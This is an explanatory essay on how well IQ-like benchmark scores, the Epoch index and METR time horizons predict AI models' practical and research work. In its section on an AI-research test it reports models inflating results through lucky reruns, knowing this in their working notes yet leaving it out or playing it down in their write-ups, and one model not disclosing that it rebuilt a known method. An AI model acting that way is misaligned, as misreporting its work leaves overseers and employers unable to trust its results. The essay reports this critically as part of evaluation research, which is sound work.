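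Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, seem to have found the reason. They merged the answer and scratchpad into a single set of numbers, some of which change slowly, and let the network read its answer only from the slow ones. They argue that the delay makes memorising harder. With the same data, parameters and computation as TRM, this network scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku, 8.4 points higher on a collection of pencil puzzles and the same on mazes. It also beat TRM's published ARC-AGI scores by 5.4 and 0.5 points, although that comparison wasn't controlled. The new design matched or beat TRM on every test, as we would expect if it were more efficient in general.

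### Equal scores from very different systems

Researchers have also tried designs other than recursive networks on these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that scored between 20 and 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1. It has no training before it is given a puzzle, and looks for the most compact description of the grids. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports 29.5 percent for a recurrent network with 150 million parameters, which needs less than a second of computing per puzzle. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2 percent on its lowest setting, but cost about 57 times as much as the recurrent network at July 2026 prices, or 11 times as much after a price cut.

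That network is cheap to run, but its developers trained it on several large collections of ARC-style puzzles, including artificial ones. CompressARC scored about as well without any prior training. By Chollet's definition, CompressARC is the more efficient learner, although the other network would look better on a chart of score against running cost.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for a short set of instructions that reproduces the example grids. It scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 percent.

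The combined score gives a rough idea of how much the puzzles solved by the two designs overlap. The neural system scored about 24 percent by itself. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that the neural system also solved, adding it would have gained nothing. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, AlexNot would have solved 13.3 percent of the remaining 76 percent, adding about 10 points. The actual gain was about 7.5 points, much closer to the second case. This is only an estimate because the scores come from different sets of puzzles, but it suggests that which puzzles are hard depends considerably on the solver's design.

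The small networks can do almost nothing outside the puzzles. TRM can't read a sentence, and Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate copies for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. TRM can give only one answer to a question, which rules out tasks with many good answers, such as writing. It scored 44.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.0 percent, but only Gemini could also write a program or summarise a contract. The 960-line program that passed IQ tests in 2003 could also do almost nothing else.

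The meaning of a system's score seems to depend more on what the system trained on than on its architecture. Vakde's network is a transformer, like most chatbots, but it is just as narrow as TRM because it also saw only puzzles in training, so TRM's recursive architecture is not to blame for its narrowness. Among these systems, a score of about 44 percent is little evidence of other abilities, whether the network is recursive or not.

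### State-space models, hybrids and diffusion models

The effects of architecture are clearer when researchers train different designs on the same text. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, by Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), compared transformers with two versions of Mamba, a state-space model. Each model had eight billion parameters, and all were trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The state-space models matched or beat the transformers on many standard benchmarks but did worse on tasks that required copying, learning from examples in the prompt, or reasoning over long texts.

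In one of those tasks, the model reads a phone book and then has to give the number for one name. Transformers could do this as long as the list fit within the context length used in training. The state-space models began to make mistakes on much shorter lists, but their wrong answers often had several correct digits, which suggests they had stored the number only approximately.

The difference follows from how the two designs store text. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token. When it reaches the question, attention compares the question with each record and retrieves the best match, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space model has a state of fixed size, which in simplified form it updates at each token:

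hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

where xₜ is the new token, h is the state, and A and B control how much the model keeps and adds. If A is 0.99, a token's contribution shrinks to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, after 500 more tokens. Mamba can adjust these values to hold on to important words, but it has to decide what is important before it sees the question. In a phone book, any of the numbers might turn out to be the one that matters.

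Training can't remove this limit altogether. A random ten-digit number contains about 33 bits of information, so a state that can hold 20,000 bits can store at most about 600 such numbers exactly. Jelassi and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a two-layer transformer can copy texts whose length grows exponentially with its size, whereas a model with a fixed-size state can't copy texts that contain more information than the state can hold. They also found that existing transformers were much better than state-space models at copying and retrieval.

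An average over standard benchmarks would hide most of this difference, because few of the questions depend on exact recall from a long text. Two models with the same average could therefore differ greatly in how well they find a clause in a contract. Recall would also have no factor loading in a sample of transformers that can all search a phone book perfectly, because their scores would not vary. In a sample that included both designs, it would mainly separate one design from the other.

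Adding a few attention layers largely solves the problem. Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid in which 7 percent of the layers were attention, 43 percent were Mamba and the rest processed each token separately. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and roughly matched or beat it on 23 long-text tasks. The hybrid had no large weakness on the tasks tested, although Krakauer attributes the weakening of the general factor after 2024 partly to such new designs.

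Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture more systematically in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models that combined ordinary attention with layers that, like Mamba, have a fixed-size memory. The models came in two sizes, each trained on a fixed amount of text. The ratio of the two layer types hardly affected how well the models predicted text, but recall improved as the share of ordinary attention rose, especially once there were fewer than three fixed-memory layers for each attention layer. A design choice can therefore strongly affect one ability while barely changing the usual measure of overall quality.

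Diffusion language models usually contain a transformer, as GPT does, but they produce text differently. They begin with a passage in which every word is hidden and fill in the words over several steps, in any order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. In its experiments, diffusion models performed about as well as conventional models trained on the same data. LLaDA was also competitive with the same-sized version of Meta's Llama 3 at learning from examples in the prompt, but the two were trained on different data.

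LLaDA did better than GPT-4o at producing the line before a given line of a poem. A conventional model learns only to predict what comes next, so knowing a poem forwards doesn't help it much to recite the poem backwards. The task is small, but it shows a difference in ability that follows from the training method.

Two designs can rank in opposite orders depending on whether an experiment compares them at equal data or equal computation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models overtake conventional ones when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, but that conventional models are ahead when computation is limited. Diffusion training hides different words each time a passage is repeated, so the model keeps learning from text after a conventional model has stopped improving on it.

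### Training one skill and measuring the rest

Training experiments test the cause of the general factor more directly than correlations do. If many skills depend on one underlying ability, practice that improves it should raise scores on tasks the model never practised. If the skills are separate, as in a "contingent" world, training in mathematics should improve only mathematics.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues first tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained for reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, planning and ordinary requests. Most of the models that had improved in mathematics improved little elsewhere. The models differed in data, size and training, so the survey can't isolate the cause.

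In a controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics in two separate ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right. The model trained by reinforcement learning also improved across other subjects, while the one trained by imitation often lost some of its general skill.

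The starting model and the subject of the training data were the same, so the training method caused the difference in results. Reinforcement learning probably used more computation, because it has the model write many attempts at each problem. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the models' internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. A likely explanation is that imitation overwrites skills the model already had, while rewarding the model's own successful attempts leaves most of them intact.

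In terms of van der Maas's mutualism, the effect of mathematics on other skills was sometimes negative under imitation and positive under the other method. Neither result fits the idea of a fixed general ability that every kind of practice improves. The poor transfer under imitation doesn't prove that the abilities are separate, since forgetting could have hidden a real benefit.

Training on puzzles can also improve performance on other tasks. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles about working out who is lying. The model also improved on problems from two American mathematics competitions. The puzzles contain no competition mathematics, so the model must have gained something that both tasks use. That could be a better ability to reason, or just a habit of writing longer solutions and checking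 them. A control model trained with the same amount of computation on a task unrelated to logic would help separate these explanations.

Transfer also depends on what the model has already learned. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on six kinds of task. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only after training on the same kind of task. The first three are common in the text that models first learn from, and the other three are rarer.

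This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning often makes existing skills more usable. A model that has read a great deal of mathematics may solve more problems once it learns to check its work, even if it practised on programming. It can't gain in the same way on a task it has barely encountered. The result supports the idea of a shared component, such as careful checking, on top of separate stores of knowledge, much as process overlap theory describes in people. It also limits how well a high IQ-like score can predict performance on unfamiliar work.

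HRM began without any knowledge of text or pictures, and 560 extra puzzles raised its score by only ten points. A language model given the same puzzles starts with general knowledge from trillions of words, so weak transfer in a tiny network isn't good evidence about transfer in a large one.

### Whether families differ only in efficiency

If architectures and training recipes changed only how much computation a model needs, equal scores would mean much the same thing in every family of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) supports this idea, using benchmark results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. The first principal component of these results explained about 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together about 97 percent.

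Within each family, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

capability = s × log₁₀(C) + k

where C is the computation, and s and k are constants for the family. Suppose s is 1 for two families, and k is −20 for the first and −21 for the second. A model from the first family trained with 10²⁴ operations has a capability of 4. The second family needs 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many, to reach the same level. Once it does, the equation predicts the same benchmark scores for both models.

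Ruan and colleagues used the relationship to predict larger models' performance on complex tasks from smaller models' results. Polo and colleagues extended the approach in *Sloth* (2024), which assumes that models have a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. Each skill grows with model size and training data, at a rate that differs between families. A family can therefore be efficient at one skill and inefficient at another, so a single number is no longer enough to describe a model's profile.

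The evidence that model families differ only in efficiency comes from transformers. The families that Ruan and colleagues analysed, such as Llama, Qwen and Pythia, are all transformers trained on overlapping collections of text. Their study was observational, so data and computation varied along with the family. Controlled experiments on other designs show exceptions. A state-space model with the same average score as a transformer can still fail the phone-book task, and TRM without attention scored zero on mazes while leading on Sudoku. The assumption that families differ mainly in efficiency is much safer for hybrids, whose results stay close to a transformer's on both standard and long-text tasks.

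## How well scores predict practical work

Employers use IQ because it correlates with results outside the test. An IQ-like score for an AI system also needs to be checked against outside results, and researchers most often use the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates it from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

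### Predicting time horizons

METR times people on the tasks, has models attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and α is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is ten hours and α is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The model will then complete half of all ten-hour tasks, 65 percent of five-hour tasks and 80 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only two hours.

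Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how well an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts these horizons. They combined 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60 percent of the models METR had also tested, then used it to predict the horizons of the rest.

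| Predictor | Variance in log horizon explained | Equivalent correlation | Models with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 85% | 0.92 | about 26 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75% | 0.87 | – |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 97% | 0.98 | about 10 |
| Median of 18 benchmarks | 62% | 0.79 | at least 5 each |

The index predicted better than most single benchmarks, much as a full IQ predicts better than most subtests. Six benchmarks, including FrontierMath, did better, but each shared at most 13 models with METR. Another 20 shared fewer than five, too few to analyse. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, resembles METR's tasks more than most benchmarks do, but it predicted the horizons worse than guessing the average. Claude models score higher on it than expected from their overall capability, and some Gemini models score lower, so specialisation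 may have made its predictions less accurate.

A correlation of 0.92 is far above the 0.2 to 0.5 found between IQ and job performance in people. The estimate is imprecise because only about ten models were left for the final test. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.98, which is still above the human figures.

Ho and colleagues' line also converts a capability score C into a horizon in minutes:

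horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a time horizon of just under four minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 corresponds to about three hours. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

Newer models allow a rough check of that conversion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. Under the old conversion, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September, should have a horizon of about 28 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the index record at 174 according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026),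 should have one of 84 hours. The conversion still works if the model that reached 27 hours scores near 166, but its estimate is about three times too high if that model was Fable 5.2.

### What a long horizon leaves out

Time horizons are closer to practical work than exam scores are, but they are still test results. The index and METR's tasks both include a lot of programming, which developers train models heavily on. The correlation of 0.92 is more like the one between people's IQ scores and their results on a supervised work sample than the one between IQ and career success.

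METR's tasks must also have a clear definition of success. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that no model METR had tested at that time succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. METR therefore added work that depends on judgement for its November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

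One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning is easy to apply in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, and hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. If so, scores are rising fastest on the tests that least resemble much of office work.

The horizons also depend on whom METR timed. Its own engineers were about ten times faster than the hired testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, so the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who does it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting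 people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. Errors of this size affect trends and rankings less than they affect a claim that some model can do a day's work.

### Choosing among the leaders

The correlation between index and horizon is high largely because the models range so widely in capability. Ho and colleagues list capabilities for 17 well-known models, from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Few customers choose between those two models. The ten best models were within about 0.2 of one another, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 if they were evenly spaced.

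Range restriction, which lowers IQ's correlation with performance among employees, has a simple formula when selection is on the test score itself:

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the correlation in the full sample, r′ the correlation in the narrow one, and u the narrow spread divided by the full spread. With r at 0.92 and u at 0.16, r′ is 0.35. This assumes that the index's errors are as large among the leaders as among older models. Among models that a company might realistically consider, then, the index may predict horizons only about as well as an ability test predicts performance among job applicants. The figure of 0.92 is what psychologists might get if they tested a sample that included both toddlers and engineers.

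Choosing between the leading models is harder because they have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A software firm that went by the overall ranking would therefore choose Astra, even though Fable 5.1 does better on software benchmarks.

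Small gaps can also change even if the models stay the same, because Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever new results arrive. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1's score had risen to 166 by late October. Training aimed at the benchmarks can also inflate a score, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of it than other developers.

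This evidence covers only chatbots and agents built on them. The small recursive networks that solve ARC puzzles can't attempt METR's tasks, so their time horizon is effectively zero whatever they score on the puzzles. An index can be a good predictor of practical work only for systems that can attempt both the tests and the work.

### Paid and realistic work

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as animations and architectural drawings. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5 percent), Grok 4 on five (2.1 percent) and GPT-5 on four (1.7 percent). Grok 4 and GPT-5 were in the opposite order on Ho and colleagues' scale, but they were only one project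 apart here. The systems succeeded on too few projects for the results to confirm or refute a ranking.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, is easier. It sets tasks from 44 occupations, each with a brief and a definite product such as a report or slides, and experts compare the model's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and experts rated just under half of its products as good as the professional's or better. GPT-5 reached about 40 percent, although on Ho and colleagues' scale it led Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, by a gap equivalent to about two doublings of the time horizon. OpenAI found that GPT-5's advantage was in accuracy and Claude's was mostly in layout and appearance. Few benchmarks measure layout, although clients care about it.

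Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six recent models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test is small, and the judges were people whose jobs were in question, but they also knew exactly what finished work should look like, which outside graders often don't.

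OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on much more work, because it covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. A single score can't show how much agents' success varies between tasks at the same company.

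On the example curve above, with α at 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 87 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed about half that share. The company also found that its models did worse on work that employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is far larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that others had extrapolated from index scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

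Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. In November, METR measured the 50 percent horizon of public models at no more than 27 hours, and a model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon. An 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours in September is therefore much longer than METR's later results support, at least for public models.

The 80 percent threshold also makes agents look worse at real work than on a benchmark. A benchmark's makers remove impossible tasks, while employees sometimes assign work that is unclear or can't be done. If 15 percent of assignments are impossible, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam addresses this objection in a reply to critics. But impossible tasks can't entirely explain a 33-fold gap, and employers need agents that can cope with unclear assignments.

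### High scorers that fell short in research

AI research is a useful case because models score very well on the programming and mathematics it requires. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new training method. Epoch AI based the test on a recent human invention, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and chose models that had never seen the paper on it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, program it, run experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

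Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous measure. But its method slowed training, and reruns had raised its score. Epoch AI's estimate falls to 15 percent when it compares results at equal training time and excludes the reruns. Fable 5's gain was 2 percent, which is effectively zero.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Both wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An employer would have to check every result from such a model, which would use up much of the time saved. Neither IQ-like scores nor human IQ scores measure honesty in reporting.

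Two newer models had probably read the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Knowing the method was not enough, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out a long project as well as coming up with ideas. However, the test covers only one invention, and Epoch AI expects models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

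CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, found a similar pattern in July 2026. Its agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both resulting papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that CRUX's members recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the result harder to explain away. However, researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, and two papers are a small sample.

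Failures on easy questions also matter because errors add up over a job with many steps. On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the best of the 18 models scored 92.4 percent. A worker who gets each of ten independent steps right 92.4 percent of the time will get the whole job right only 45 percent of the time. A person or a well-designed agent can notice a slip and go back, but a score that counts each question once doesn't measure that ability.

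Work also gives people the chance to improve. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week usually avoids it in the second, but in most benchmarks nothing carries over from one question to the next. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, based on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, was therefore designed to test learning from experience. There is little need to test this in an IQ test because nearly everyone who takes one can learn from a week at work.

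### Successes of the same generation

The same generation of models has done work that few or no people could do. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. In December Anthropic published its model Claude's solution to the famous invariant subspace problem. An unreleased model found that solution, so there is no public index score to compare with the result.

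Less capable models can also succeed at practical work. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, so a model can rank well below the top and still be capable of serious work or serious harm.

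Whether someone can check the answer only partly explains the mixed record. It is consistent with models' success at proofs and attacks, and with METR's finding that judgement lags behind, but models failed the training-method test even though it had a numerical score. One difference is that a model can try thousands of steps in a proof with few resources, while each training experiment uses up part of a fixed budget, so the model must choose well before it gets any feedback.

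Models can also be valuable without being able to do a job alone. Claude Fable 5 gained almost nothing when it had to invent a training method by itself, but it was clearly a more useful assistant than the older Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The study randomly assigned people to one of the two models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The group with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task and an easily measured goal, but random assignment makes it better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own tools.

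Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also relies partly on how fast Anthropic's models have risen on the Epoch index, so it isn't an independent test of whether the index predicts useful work.

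In September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model cheaply. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### Human-test IQ beside practical results

No published study seems to have correlated models' scores on human IQ tests with their practical results. The table lists scores from Tracking AI's puzzles, the Epoch index and the training-method test for the few models scored on more than one of them.

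| Model | IQ, unpublished puzzles | IQ, Mensa puzzles | Epoch index | Share of human gain in the training-method test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 130 | – | – | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 136 | 145 | 162 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 151 | 164 | not comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 151 | 166 | not comparable |

The last two models probably already knew the human method, which leaves only two for comparing IQ with research performance. The one with the higher IQ did better, but any two points with different values correlate at either 1 or −1, so the correlation is meaningless. Even with all four models, the IQ scores would be too close together for a useful comparison. Fable 5.1 and Astra are both at the Mensa test's ceiling, so their scores can't predict the three-point difference between them on software benchmarks.

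A proper study would give several dozen old and new models the same unpublished IQ test and the same realistic tasks. The two sets of scores would probably correlate highly, because older models such as GPT-4o are worse than newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra at both puzzles and office work. The more useful results would be how much of that correlation remains among models of the same release month and price, and whether adding IQ scores to an ordinary benchmark index improves predictions of practical work.

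### The right order of models, the wrong comparison with people

A score can rank models correctly and still be misleading about how they compare with people. Suppose we rate the quality of work from 0 to 100, and people with an IQ of 100 average 55, while those with 130 average 70. Suppose also that models with an IQ of 130 average 40, while those with 150 average 50. In both groups, each additional IQ point goes with half a point more quality, but people of average IQ still do better work on average than models with 150.

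In psychologists' terms, the two groups have the same slope but different intercepts. The score would predict work equally well within each group, so an analyst who looked only at models would see nothing wrong. But a manager who reads that a model has an IQ of 150 would be wrong to expect the work of a person with that score. Epoch AI's test of its own work fits this description, since the models that lead the index still fell short of an ordinary employee.

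When a model and a person have the same puzzle score, either may do better at practical work, depending on the task. The model probably does better when the work needs knowledge from many fields, and worse when it needs an understanding of what a particular client wants. Because the gap varies with the kind of work, no single correction could convert a model's IQ into a human equivalent.

Tools also shift the intercept. MINT Research notes that the harness change that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 also cut the amount of text the model produced to a sixth. An agent may do far more than a benchmark suggests in an office that gives it files, a way to test its work and a colleague to ask, and less in one that only pastes questions into a chat window. Many of the scores in Ho and colleagues' data come from outside sources, which generally used different harnesses for different models,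 so the index partly measures the harnesses too.

A company that has already decided to use AI may only need to know how the models rank. One still choosing between a model and a person for a job needs to know how models compare with people, and the best evidence for that is a trial on its own work.

### No good y-axis

Even among models, it is easier to establish the order than the size of the gaps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no scale on which one more unit always stands for the same improvement. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but equal differences in test scores don't always represent equal differences in ability. Someone who gets six out of ten mathematics questions right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better.

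Lewis divides the problem into two steps, one from the score to what the test measures and one from there to what we care about. A modest correlation at each step is usually enough to tell which of two models is probably better. To tell how much better, both steps have to follow something close to a law. For example, running speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10 percent faster isn't 10 percent better at football.

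The units of the Epoch index depend on the choice of an S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but concedes that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate. Lewis replies that the data can't establish even the first claim. The choice of curve changes the overall results only slightly, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

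Time horizons are measured in real units, but the size of an improvement still depends on the scale used. METR's horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to the horizon, this single version update improved AI by 426 minutes, more than all earlier research combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is a moderate step of 1.3 doublings. Lewis prefers the logarithmic scale, arguing that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might need an hour for a problem that would take a beginner months, but few people would call the student a thousand times more capable.

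AI progress looks steady on the index, which rises in a nearly straight line, and explosive on the horizon, which follows a steep exponential curve. The two measures rank the models in much the same way, and Lewis regards them as the same trend plotted on two scales.

His argument also weakens the case that the index and the horizon confirm each other. Both show faster progress from 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Researchers released many new reasoning benchmarks at about the same time, and these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones on the index's measure. METR's task suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply. Steady progress would therefore appear to speed up on both scales as models moved from the older or shorter tasks to the newer or longer ones.

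A shared distortion of this kind could raise the 85 percent that Ho and colleagues found, because their line depends on the spacing between models. It would not change the models' order on either measure. Lewis suggests money may be the least bad unit, since employers already pay for labour by the hour. But the value of a model's work also depends on the model's price, how much checking the work needs, and what the employer would otherwise have paid a person to do it.
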